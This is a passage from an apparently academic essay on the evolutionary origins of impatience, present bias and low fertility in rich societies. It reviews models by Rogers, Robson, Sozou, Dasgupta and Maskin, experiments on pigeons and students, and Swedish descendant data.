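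Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, added sexual reproduction. A mother can eat some food now or save it for her daughter to eat when she reaches her mother's present age. Their reproductive prospects at that age are the same, so the food would help either equally. But a rare gene in the mother has only a 50 per cent chance of being in her daughter, so selection favours saving the food only if it at least doubles by then. If a generation lasts 29 years and the population isn't growing, the food must grow by ln 2/29, or 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers concluded that the long-term real interest rate should be about 2 per cent a year, because in equilibrium people's preferences must match both fitness and the terms on which they can borrow and lend.

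The figure is close to real market rates, which made the argument attractive. But Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that the conclusion does not follow. Rogers's calculation holds only if the mother is indifferent to saving a little more food, and she may not want to save any. Suppose the interest rate is 3 per cent and two mothers, aged 20 and 30, each have a newborn daughter. Over twenty years the younger mother's savings would grow by a factor of 1.8, less than the 2 needed to make saving worthwhile, so she should save nothing for her daughter's twentieth year. Over thirty years the older mother's savings would grow by a factor of 2.5, so she should save more. No single interest rate can leave both mothers indifferent.

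Robson and Szentes also objected to how Rogers valued a daughter. He used Ronald Fisher's reproductive value, which counts a person's expected future offspring, discounted for population growth. This measure treats all offspring as identical, but a child whose mother saved for her has better prospects than a sister who got nothing. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers who followed Rogers's formula would save too little. Rogers also ignored the chance that the daughter would die before she could eat the food.

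Robson and Szentes kept his basic idea that selection gives parents a utility function that adds up the reproductive value of everyone their choices affect. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) extends this idea to parents who divide resources between their children and their own survival. They found that younger people may well be "too impatient" and older people "too patient". Relatedness thus affects impatience, but it doesn't imply a rate of 2 per cent.

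### A gap between the theory and the estimates

Adding population growth to mortality also gives a low discount rate. Population growth averaged close to zero over human evolution, so mortality must account for nearly all of the rate. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, who used data on recent hunter-gatherers to put yearly mortality in our evolutionary past at 1 per cent for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds. A typical adult should therefore discount by about 2 per cent a year, but some studies of modern people estimate rates of 12 to 20 per cent.

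Robson and Robalino try to explain a discount rate of only about 5 per cent, which covers most estimates made outside the laboratory. Careful experiments often produce higher rates, but they doubt that these describe ordinary life. They suggest that people may find it hard to compare amounts of money at different dates, much as Oprea's subjects found it hard to combine several amounts. *Complexity and Time* (2023), by Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea, supports this by applying the idea of the deterministic mirror to delay. Subjects valued rewards that were paid immediately but shrank step by step, as a delayed reward does under discounting, and showed much the same anomalies as in choices about real delays. High laboratory rates may therefore reflect difficulty with the calculation as well as impatience, and leaving them out makes the gap much easier to close.

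Ancestral births suggest a rate above 2 per cent. Suppose that the chance of survival is S at every age, and write Φ for λ/S, the factor by which a creature discounts one period's delay. The Euler-Lotka equation becomes

1 = x₁/Φ + x₂/Φ² + x₃/Φ³,

and mortality has dropped out. If births stay the same, a higher death rate lowers growth by exactly as much as it raises mortality, so the discount rate doesn't change. It equals the rate at which the type would grow if nobody died before the end of their childbearing years.

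Robson and Robalino calculate this rate from Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's study of the Ache, who hunted and gathered in Paraguay until the twentieth century. Ache women in their prime had about 0.15 daughters a year. If women have daughters at this rate from age 15 to 45 and nobody dies, the population grows by 5.5 per cent a year. Ordinary deaths of 2 per cent a year would still leave growth of 3.5 per cent, enough to double the population every twenty years. Our ancestors' numbers did not keep doubling, so something else must have limited their growth.

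### Catastrophes that strike every age

Robson and Samuelson suggest disasters that everyone faces together, such as epidemics and failed harvests. Suppose a disaster kills the same proportion of people at every age. A woman who waits until afterwards to have a child may die in the disaster, but if she survives, her child will make up a correspondingly larger share of the reduced population. These two effects cancel, so her discount rate is still the 2 per cent chance of an ordinary death plus the 3.5 per cent by which the population grows in ordinary years.

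The growth factor in any year is λS̃, where S̃ is the share of people who survive that year's shared risk and λ is the growth factor without that risk. The long-run growth rate is ln λ plus the average of ln S̃. Births affect only ln λ, so a disaster of this kind doesn't change the trade-off between early and late births, however much it slows growth.

In Robson and Robalino's example, disasters must lower yearly growth by 3.5 percentage points. A 5 per cent chance each year of losing half the population would be enough, as would a 1 per cent chance of losing 97 per cent. The second disaster adds only about 1 percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of dying, but it slows growth by 3.5 points because everyone faces it at once.

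The three populations below all have zero long-run growth, but their discount rates differ. The birth figures in the first row assume that the risk of death is the same at every age.

| Daughters per woman per year, ages 15 to 45 | Ordinary deaths per year | Growth in ordinary years | Shared disasters | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 2% | 0% | None | 2% |
| 0.15 | 5.5% | 0% | None | 5.5% |
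| 0.15 | 2% | 3.5% | Yes | 5.5% |

Some of the 3.5 points could instead be deaths in childhood. Ordinary mortality of 2 per cent a year implies that 26 per cent of children die before they turn 15. If half of all children did, with births and adult deaths unchanged, the population would grow by only about 2 per cent a year between disasters. Adults should then discount at about 4 per cent, because the deaths of small children slow growth without lowering adults' chances of surviving the year.

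Recent hunter-gatherer groups have often grown by more than 2 per cent a year, which would be puzzling if their way of life normally kept numbers steady. Gurven and Kaplan suggest that human populations may have followed a sawtooth pattern, with long periods of growth ending in sudden collapse, an idea that Robson and Samuelson's model formalises. They also mention the possibility that recent groups are a poor guide to the past.

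Robson and Robalino add genetic evidence. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues inferred from the DNA of living people that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed there for about 100,000 years. This period coincides with an unfavourable change in climate and a gap in the fossil record. However, the geneticists Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song have argued that the collapse is probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula consider the evidence for it insufficient.

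Even if the collapse happened, a single collapse is far too few to support the argument. To cancel growth of 3.5 per cent a year, a population would have to lose 99 per cent of its members about once every 130 years, or 7,600 times in a million years. One collapse slows average growth over a million years by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Robson and Robalino cite the collapse to show that severe disasters can happen, and they concede that such a prolonged episode doesn't fit their assumption that each year's risk is independent.

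Smaller and more frequent disasters are easier to believe in, but the argument works only if they strike a whole type at once. If bands in many separate valleys suffer independent disasters, and survivors move between valleys often enough to refill the empty ones, the type as a whole loses about the same share each year. A 1 per cent yearly chance of each band losing 97 per cent of its members would then slow the type's growth by only about 1 percentage point, leaving 2.5 points unexplained. The argument therefore depends on how far apart our ancestors lived and how often they mixed.

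The disasters must also strike all ages equally. Robson and Samuelson show that if small shocks hit some ages harder than others, unpredictably but with equal variability at each age, the discount rate is a little lower than under uniform disasters and falls as a person gets older. If the shocks instead affect how well infants of younger and older parents survive, the rate can rise with the parent's age. In both cases the rate depends on the person's age rather than on how far away the reward is. A person would therefore make the same choice between rewards at 40 and 41 whether deciding at 20 or at 39, and has no reason to abandon an earlier plan.

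### Lending food to the young

Foragers have to eat most of their food soon after they get it, so it isn't obvious how their patience could have affected how many children they had. Robson and Robalino answer that a band can transfer food between people of different ages even if it can't store food from year to year. Among the Ache, the Hiwi and the Hadza, three groups who lived by hunting and gathering into the twentieth century, the young eat far more than they produce and adults produce far more than they eat. Chimpanzees get milk from their mothers but otherwise mostly feed themselves.

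Suppose a band of 122 people has a constant size and the survival chances from the first example, so that 50 are of age one, 40 of age two and 32 of age three. The youngest produce no food while they learn to hunt, those of age two produce 2.25 units each, and the oldest produce 1 unit each, for a total of 122 units. If food adds to births in the same way at every age, the best arrangement is to give everyone 1 unit.

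A young person therefore receives 1 unit and, if she reaches age two, gives 1.25 units to the next generation. This works like a loan at 25 per cent interest, with the interest covering the one in five who die before they can give anything back. Her type can trade early births for later ones at the same rate. The arrangement is sustainable only if enough people live to give back what they received. Robson and Robalino show that a group with human appetites and skills but the death rates of chimpanzees would run a large and permanent deficit.

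The example shows that the discount rate mattered to foragers, but a band could share its food equally without any member being impatient. For selection to act on individual preferences, people had to choose for themselves when to consume. Robson and Robalino suggest that people could make such choices by making and keeping possessions such as bows and arrows, which even the fairly egalitarian Ache owned privately. They also say it isn't clear how selfish individuals could sustain sharing food so widely. Rogers points out that choices about when to consume are much older, since any animal that builds a nest or burrow puts off immediate consumption. Selection may therefore have acted on patience long before people shared meat.

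### Patience across countries

If births and deaths shaped the evolution of impatience, populations with different histories might differ in how impatient they are. A 2018 survey by Armin Falk and colleagues measured patience, attitudes to risk and other traits in 80,000 people from 76 countries. Among countries with a long history of settlement, Sweden was one of the most patient and Egypt was among the impatient ones. Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke and Falk found in 2020 that populations whose ancestors separated earlier differ more in such traits.

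Robson and Robalino propose comparing these figures with ancestral birth and death rates. In their simplest model, survival and birth rates are the same at all ages and the population is constant. If the chance of surviving each period is 90 per cent, each adult needs 0.41 offspring a period to keep numbers steady and should discount by a factor of 1.11 a period. If it is 80 per cent, each adult needs 0.51 offspring and should discount by a factor of 1.25. People whose ancestors had high birth and death rates should therefore be more impatient today. Robson and Robalino ask whether Egypt had such a history and Sweden the opposite, but they don't have the data to answer.

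Birth rates would make a better test than death rates. In the table above, the first and third populations have the same ordinary mortality and long-run growth, but one should discount at 2 per cent and the other at 5.5. A researcher who compared only their ordinary death rates would wrongly expect them to be equally patient, but could find the difference by comparing how many daughters they had each year.

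A correlation between ancestral births and modern patience could have other explanations. Oded Galor and Ömer Özak argue that agriculture shaped people's patience. Parents could have taught patience to their children without any genetic change. Patience may also adjust within a lifetime, and Robson and Robalino show that it should if surroundings change rarely and people can tell when they do. Margo Wilson and Martin Daly found that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier. The formula would explain this if the wider population kept growing at the same rate, because no fall in growth would then offset a woman's higher risk of dying.

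Comparing people who grew up in the same place but whose ancestors migrated from different countries would remove most of the effect of local conditions, but it would not separate genes from upbringing, since both come from the same parents.

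## Present bias: why plans to wait are abandoned

A person who discounts the future at a constant rate is impatient but keeps to her plans. If she needs 5.5 per cent more to wait a year, she needs the same premium whether the year starts tomorrow or in two decades, so she has no reason to change her mind as time passes. But people do change their minds. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin suggested in 1999 that most of us, asked in February, would rather do seven hours of painful paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but would put it off as 1 April came closer. Robert Strotz noted in 1956 that people who start saving for Christmas early in the year may spend the money on a summer holiday.

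Hyperbolic discounting usually means discounting at a higher rate over short delays than over long ones. In its strict form, a reward t months away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, where k is a constant. Present bias is the extra weight that such a curve gives to the present. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists use the term hyperbolic discounting for two patterns. In the first, a person asked on the same day about two pairs of rewards is more patient about the pair that is further off. In the second, a person offered one pair of rewards switches from the larger, later one to the smaller, sooner one as they approach. Only the second pattern involves abandoning a plan, and an explanation of the first need not explain the second.

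### A danger of unknown size

Suppose a blackbird waits for raspberries to ripen, and a flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows come at a known, constant rate of λ a month, the fruit survives t months with probability e^(−λt), and the bird should discount at a constant rate. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, asked what happens if the rate is constant but unknown. Let the bird's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small dangers are more likely than large ones. The chance that the fruit survives is then the average of e^(−λt) over all possible dangers:

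∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The curve flattens because only rewards with a low risk of being lost are likely to last many months, and waiting one more month for those rewards adds little risk.

If k = 1 per month, a person offered 100 now or 150 in a month values the 150 at 150/2, or 75, so she takes the 100. If she chooses between 100 in six months and 150 in seven, she values the first at 100/7, or 14.3, and the second at 150/8, or 18.8, so she prefers to wait.

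After six months without a loss, she should lower her estimate of the danger, because only one reward in seven lasts that long on average. Her beliefs still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean has dropped from 1 to 1/7. The chance of surviving the next month is therefore 7/8, which makes the 150 worth 131, and she still prefers to wait. Dasgupta and Maskin hold that a person who learns in this way should grow more determined to keep to her plan. In this calculation her preference stays exactly as strong, because she had already allowed for what six safe months would teach her when she made the plan. The ratio of 131 to 100 is the same as the ratio of 18.8 to 14.3 at that time.

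She abandons the plan if, after six months, she has not lowered her estimate of the mean danger from 1. She then values the 150 at 75 and takes the 100, giving up almost a quarter of what waiting was worth. An unexpected danger could also change her mind, for example if someone she knows nothing about takes charge of the reward in the sixth month. Taking the 100 would then be sensible. If she had expected the danger, she would have planned to take the 100 from the start.

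A known danger that declines over time doesn't produce reversals either. Suppose crows are common in June and rare in September. The choice between fruit in August and fruit in September depends only on the danger between those dates, which is the same whether the bird decides in May or in late July.

Sozou's model therefore explains why the answers to two questions differ, but not why anyone would abandon a plan, unless she ignores evidence in front of her. The model also makes a claim about beliefs that researchers can check separately. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides the model into two assumptions, that people's estimate of the chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that they value the reward at its statistical expected value. Together these assumptions rule out a dislike of waiting itself.

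### Rewards that may come early

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the bird knows the danger from the crows but doesn't know exactly when the fruit will ripen. In an example with invented numbers, raspberries worth 100 calories are expected to ripen in five days, and blackberries worth 130 in ten. Either fruit may ripen early, with an 8 per cent chance on each day before its expected date. The crows come at a rate of 10 per cent a day. The bird can watch only one bush at a time.

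| Days passed with no ripe fruit | Value of waiting for raspberries | Value of waiting for blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 75 |
| 2 | 78 | 82 |
| 4 | 91 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 94 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and wants to switch during the fourth day. If neither fruit could ripen early, it would prefer the raspberries all along, because blackberries that are five days further off are worth only 79 per cent as much.

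Each day without fruit changes the value of waiting at a bush in two ways. The expected date of ripening gets closer, which raises the value in proportion to its current level. A chance of early ripening has also passed, which lowers the value in proportion to the full reward. When waiting is equally valuable at both bushes, the increase is the same for both, but the decrease is larger for the blackberries because they offer more calories. Whenever the two values are equal, another day without fruit therefore makes the raspberries more valuable than the blackberries, so the bird can switch only once, from the blackberries to the raspberries.

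The proof assumes that at some moment before the smaller reward is due, the bird values the two equally. It also assumes that the chance of a reward arriving on a given day, if it hasn't arrived yet, is at least as high for the smaller reward as for the larger, but that this chance times the reward's size is no larger for the smaller one. If the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 130, the raspberries' daily chance must be between 1 and 1.3 times the blackberries'. If only the raspberries could ripen early, each day without them would make them less attractive, and the bird would have no reason to switch to them.

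Dasgupta and Maskin also calculate both values on the assumption that neither fruit has ripened yet, but a bird watching the blackberries cannot know whether the raspberries have ripened. By day four there is a 32 per cent chance that the raspberries have ripened and gone. A bird that allowed for this would value a switch at only 62 calories and would stay with the blackberries. The model works better when the smaller reward is visibly still available, as when someone offers a second chance to choose.

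A bird that switches in these conditions is choosing correctly, and it would not commit to its first choice even if it could. The inherited urge to switch leads to mistakes in unusual cases. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can tell how large a reward is and when it will probably come, but not how likely it is to come early, so selection fits the urge to the average case. In a laboratory where food always comes on schedule and nobody steals it, waiting for the larger reward would be best, but the animal would still feel the urge to switch.

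### Pigeons that tie their own hands

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in 1972, and George Ainslie in 1974, gave pigeons a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The birds pecked one of two keys and could switch before the small reward arrived. Pecking a third key at the start prevented switching. As Dasgupta and Maskin summarise the results, many pigeons that first chose the larger reward later switched to the smaller, and few switched the other way. Hardly any pigeons used the third key often in early rounds. Those that came to use it regularly were mostly birds that had kept switching to the smaller reward, and many of them then got the larger reward.

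This fits an inherited urge combined with learning, because a pigeon would need many rounds to learn that food in the box never comes early. It also fits any other theory in which the smaller reward becomes more attractive as it gets closer, since the pigeons' choices can't show where the urge came from.

Biologists have a rival explanation that needs no discounting, derived from Crawford Holling's 1959 work on foraging. Animals in experiments choose repeatedly, so they may be trying to get as much food as possible per unit of time. Suppose a pigeon can have 2 pellets after 2 seconds or 4 pellets after 6. The first option gives 1 pellet per second and the second gives 0.67, so it takes the first. If both rewards are delayed by another 10 seconds, the rates are 0.17 and 0.25, and it prefers the second. A pigeon that counts only the remaining seconds will therefore prefer the larger reward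 at first. After 8 seconds both rates are 0.5, and from then on it prefers the smaller one. Switching lowers its rate over the whole round from 4 pellets every 16 seconds to 2 every 12.

This rule produces the same curve as Sozou's. If each round includes a fixed pause of τ seconds, a reward after t seconds yields food at a rate proportional to 1/(τ + t), which is proportional to 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1/τ. An experimenter can lengthen the pause after the smaller reward until every round takes equally long, so that the larger reward always yields more food per second. But an animal that ignores the pause will still look impatient. The fitted curve alone cannot show which beliefs produced the choices, as *The anatomy of choice* also notes.

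Animals in experiments also discount larger rewards less, possibly because waiting uses energy. If waiting uses 40 calories, a bird should take 100 calories now over 130 later, but should wait for 1,300 instead of taking 1,000 now.

Dasgupta and Maskin concede that researchers know much about reversals in only a few kinds of animal, mainly pigeons, starlings and humans. Their model allows for a species that never reverses if its usual food does not meet the conditions on early arrival. A proper test would measure how food arrives for several species in the wild and check whether those whose food meets the conditions are the ones that reverse.

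### A discount rate tied to age

Robson and Samuelson derive a falling discount rate without assuming uncertainty about whether or when a reward will come. The rate can fall with age if shared disasters strike some ages harder than others. With three ages, delaying a birth from the first to the second exposes it to one more shared shock, as does delaying it from the second to the third. The later exposure adds less to the swings in the type's numbers because people who reach the third age have fewer births ahead of them.

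An experimenter could easily mistake a discount rate that is higher at 20 than at 40 for present bias, because a woman questioned at 20 would be more patient about rewards at 40 and 41 than about rewards at 20 and 21. But a rate that depends on age gives her no reason to abandon a plan. She would abandon it only if the higher rate always applied to the coming year, whatever her age.

Robson and Samuelson criticise Sozou, as well as Dasgupta and Maskin, for assuming that selection favours the largest total consumption, regardless of when it comes. In a growing population, early births are worth more even when there is no risk of losing a reward. This criticism has little effect on the blackbird model, because the proof still holds when a constant extra discount is added to the rate at which the crows come.

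Dasgupta and Maskin build the ordinary risks of foraging into people's tastes, so that people treat a guaranteed payment as though it might come early. Robson and Samuelson also object to this step. They accept that selection may have shaped tastes this way, but they would first check whether human behaviour can be explained without assuming it.

### How much of the curve is arithmetic

Most evidence for hyperbolic discounting in people comes from questions about money. Subjects say how much money today would be as good as 50 dollars in a month or a year, and the monthly discount rate their answers imply falls as the delay grows. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tests whether this pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation, using the shrinking payments mentioned in the previous section.

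In one experiment, 500 people answered 18 questions about delayed payments and 18 matching questions about payments with no delay. For example, one question asked about 50 dollars paid in twelve months, and the matching question asked about 50 dollars that shrank by 4 per cent twelve times and was paid at once. The right answer to the second question is 30.64 dollars, and any other answer costs the subject money. Subjects undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. A standard formula for present bias multiplies the value of everything later than the present by a factor β, on top of ordinary discounting, so a β of 1 means no present bias. Fitting this formula to the immediate payments gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of present bias.

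People who made larger errors with shrinking payments also tended to be more hyperbolic about real delays. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in how hyperbolic people were, though careless answers would weaken the correlation. In a separate group of 645, those who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially. Writing the amounts or delays as algebraic expressions made the answers of another 302 people more hyperbolic.

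Sozou's model explains why people discount distant months at a lower rate, but the same pattern appears when no time passes and nothing can go wrong. The shape of the discount curve is therefore weak evidence that a danger of unknown size shaped human patience, though it might have.

The difficulty of the calculation is only part of the explanation. Some experiments delay both payments by the same amount. The gap between the payments stays the same, so the calculation stays about as hard, and Enke and colleagues find that its difficulty does not distort estimates from these experiments. If people become more patient when both payments are delayed, the nearness of the first payment must itself matter.

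### Work now or work next week

Money is also a poor stand-in for consumption. A student who receives 20 dollars today doesn't have to spend it today, and if she can borrow and save, her answers may reflect only the interest rates available to her. She may also doubt that the experimenter will pay her later. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, working paper 2013, final version 2015) therefore compared choices about money with choices about tedious work.

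The experiment ran for seven weeks with 102 people at Berkeley, and those who finished received 100 dollars in the last week. The jobs were copying blurred Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and a single task took a little under a minute. In week 1, each person divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Each task done in week 2 removed between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks from week 3, depending on the question. In week 2, on the day the first batch was due, they answered the same questions again. One answer, drawn at random, decided how much work they did.

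The main analysis covers 80 people. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but in week 2 they cut this to 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimated β was 0.89 for work and 0.99 for money paid at dates three weeks apart, the latter statistically indistinguishable from 1. The correlation between the two estimates was −0.05, so people who were present-biased about work were no more likely to be so about money. The final version by Augenblick and colleagues also reports very limited inconsistency over money.

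In week 4, the students could choose to make their early plans much more likely to count than their later revisions. When this cost nothing, 47 of the 80 chose it. Those 47 had cut their immediate work in week 2 by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others, so, as with the pigeons, those who changed their minds more were the ones who chose to commit. But when commitment cost 25 cents, about nine in ten preferred to stay flexible. The average cut was only about two minutes of work, so they may not have thought commitment was worth much.

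The difficulty of the sum is unlikely to explain the switch, because the students answered the same questions both times. Dasgupta and Maskin's model could explain it as the result of an urge that evolved for less predictable events. Acting on that urge would not have been sensible in the experiment, because the model needs some chance that a chore will fall due early, and the Berkeley students knew exactly when they would have to work.

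The experiment may understate present bias. Each answer given in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of counting, so a student who gave herself less work could not be sure of doing less that day. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger found a related effect with money in 2012. People preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80 per cent chance. But they became more patient when the chances were 50 and 40 per cent, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the earlier one.

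People may also abandon plans because they were too optimistic when they made them. In a real-effort experiment, Gibson and his co-authors told people about their own past choices, since optimists and people with present bias should react differently to this information. The results were consistent with optimism and ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency. Optimism may also explain why so few of the Berkeley students would give up 25 cents for commitment, since people who expect to keep to their plans see no reason to pay for it.

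## Small families in rich societies

Small families in rich countries are the hardest case for the claim that people maximise fitness. Most people there choose to have few children although they could afford to raise more, and the number of children a person has is very nearly the same thing as fitness. Overeating or spending savings early affects a person's number of descendants only indirectly.

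### How far births have fallen

Demographers measure family size by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at today's rate for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (Ritchie, 2026) puts the world rate at almost 5 in 1950. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a more recent rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Africa's rate has fallen from almost 7 in the 1970s to almost 4 (Our World in Data, 2024).

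More than half of all countries now have fertility below replacement. Almost a fifth are below 1.4 births per woman, including China, South Korea and Italy, according to Newser's summary of UN figures. The Statesman's *India’s fertility rate falls below replacement level* reports that India is now below replacement too. India and China have over a third of the world's people, and with Europe and most of the Americas they make up a majority. In a paper of August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the world as a whole has probably fallen below replacement this year. They expect its population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects, as Aris (2026) notes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

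The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) date the first large falls in births to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and several generations earlier in France. Much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985.

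In many pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth and status had more children. In modern societies that link is weak or reversed, which Daniel Vining in 1986 called "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". People who have small families pass up a large reproductive advantage. A type whose members raised three children each would double every generation relative to a type that raised one and a half, and would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in under seven generations. In the earlier example of a penalty for leaving visible food, the same change took 460 generations. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition as evidence that people give up offspring for other goods, and writers on AI cite contraception to make a similar point about trained systems.

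### Fewer children, better provided for

One explanation is that small families maximise fitness over several generations rather than one. Parents who have two children can give each of them more schooling and money, and those children may then leave more descendants. The advantage would have to be large, because a couple with two children has as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if its children have twice as many children each.

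Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* with 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009.

Descendants of small families were more successful. After allowing for the parents' social class, people from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, than people from families of one or two. The advantage of a small family was greatest among the well-off. It mostly lasted into the third generation but weakened over time. Family size explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the children, 1.1 per cent among the grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among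 the great-grandchildren.

The schooling and money did not lead to more births. Beyond the first generation, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to age 16 or marry by 40, and they had no more children. To estimate each person's fitness, Goodman and colleagues added up the further children each living descendant could expect at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates. They weighted these by relatedness, at one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild and so on. Fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even in the largest families. The number of children that maximized fitness was therefore far above the actual average of 1.7.

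Hillard Kaplan and colleagues had reached a similar result in 1995 with about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The children of men with larger families were less educated and poorer, but the men's number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to their number of children. Goodman and colleagues doubted that the Albuquerque sample was representative, and the study followed families only as far as the grandchildren. The Swedish data avoid both problems.

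Neither study assigned people to family sizes at random. Parents healthy enough to raise many children may have passed on their health, which would partly hide any harm that a large family does to each child's reproduction. But two children produce as many grandchildren as four only if each has twice as many children, so this health advantage would have to double the number of grandchildren per child to hide a harm that large.

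James Boone and Karen Kessler suggested in 1999 that high status leads to more descendants in the long run because the rich survive rare disasters that kill the poor. Since families of the same status share this risk, one terrible generation can outweigh many good ones. If low-status families multiply by 1.5 every generation, high-status families only replace themselves, and a disaster strikes every ten generations, the high-status families must survive each disaster at 58 times the rate of the others to keep up. Few famines or epidemics have been so selective. Sweden had no such disaster between 1915 and 2009, so the Uppsala data cannot rule out the idea, but they contradict the claim that small families lead to more descendants in ordinary times.

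The better-off Uppsala families started having children one or two years later in most generations, and by 2009 they had fewer great-great-grandchildren. But Goodman and colleagues point out that where fertility is below replacement, a shorter generation only brings a family line to extinction sooner. At a fertility rate of 1.4, a population shrinks by about 1.4 per cent a year, and young adults in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of around a tenth of a per cent. Adding the growth rate to the risk of death gives these adults a negative discount rate, so of two otherwise equal births, the later one adds more to a type's share. Waiting then lowers fitness only because people who wait tend to have fewer children.

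### Whether selection helped to start the decline

Having fewer children may once have left people with more descendants in the long run. Oded Galor and Marc Klemp studied the genealogy of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Couples who could conceive fastest had the most children, but couples of moderate fecundity had the most descendants after several generations.

Galor and Omer Moav had argued in 2002 that this kind of advantage helped cause the transition. In their model, families inherit different preferences between having many children and having well-educated ones. Parents must work long enough to feed themselves before they can spend time on children, and that time is limited to a fixed share of their lives. The invented numbers below show what happens when the limit is 40 per cent.

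| | Income (1 = bare subsistence) | Time for children | Time per child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer numbers, poor economy | 1.25 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Prefer education, poor economy | 1.6 | 37.5% | 15% | 2.5 |
| Prefer numbers, rich economy | 4 | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Prefer education, rich economy | 6 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

In a poor economy, educated people earn more, need less time to feed themselves and can raise more children, even though each child takes more time. At this rate, their share of the population would grow from 1 per cent to half in about 21 generations. As they become more common, technology advances faster and education becomes more valuable, until every family invests in it. Births then fall for everyone. Hunger no longer limits family size, so the advantage passes to people who prefer having more children.

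Parents could pass on the preference through genes or teaching, but Galor and Moav did not measure it. The Quebec study supports the trade-off but does not show that families inherited a taste for education. Births in Asia and Latin America fell within two decades, too fast for selection in each country to have caused the decline. The argument is more plausible for the first transition, after which technology and schooling could have spread to other countries. It remains unsettled, partly because the same economic history fits any account in which rising returns to education lower births without selection.

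### Old wants in new surroundings

If investing in children once gave parents more descendants, parents may still want to invest now that it no longer does. Kaplan and colleagues develop this mismatch explanation. A forager's wealth consists mostly of food and skill. How well a woman eats and how long she breastfeeds affect how soon she can conceive again, so a better-provided woman has more children whether or not she plans to. Money and land broke this link between wealth and fertility, because the hormones that control ovulation do not respond to them.

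Parents also evolved to invest more in each child when skills are more valuable. In a modern economy, wages depend heavily on schooling, so parents pay for more of it. If income doubles but the cost of raising a child who can compete for good jobs triples, a family that could afford four children can now afford fewer than three. Better child survival adds to the cost, since parents can expect to support nearly every child to adulthood.

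Education also delays childbearing, as does the search for a partner with good prospects, and some people find they have waited too long. Suppose every couple wants two children, but 20 per cent have one fewer and 30 per cent have one more, so the average is 2.1. Reliable contraception prevents the extra births but doesn't help couples who have fewer children than they want, so the average falls to 1.8 although nobody wants fewer children than before.

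Small families in rich societies fit the models of intermediate goods well. Samuelson and Swinkels reasoned that a taste for sex makes a separate taste for courtship unnecessary. In the same way, ancestors who liked sex and cared for the babies that followed had little need for a separate desire for many children. Concern for relative standing can push family size down further. When all parents spend more on tutoring, no child gains rank, but every child costs more. Parents who care how their children compare with others have reason to keep spending even as everyone gets richer.

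Kaplan and colleagues compared these predictions with a national survey of American families and the Albuquerque sample. They found a good deal of support but did not consider it decisive, because they had run some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

Swedish men do not fit a simple version of the account, in which those with the most to gain from schooling have the fewest children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers who were called up for military service and finds that those in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest group had 0.14 more. In Uppsala, too, men from better-off families had more children, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. Higher status therefore still seems to lead Swedish men to have somewhat more children, though far fewer than their incomes could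 support.

Mismatch is better at explaining why people have fewer children than they could than at explaining how many they have. It is consistent with a fertility rate of 1.9 in one rich country and 1.2 in another, so the difference has to come from something else, such as the price of schooling, the age at marriage or local custom.

### Copying small families

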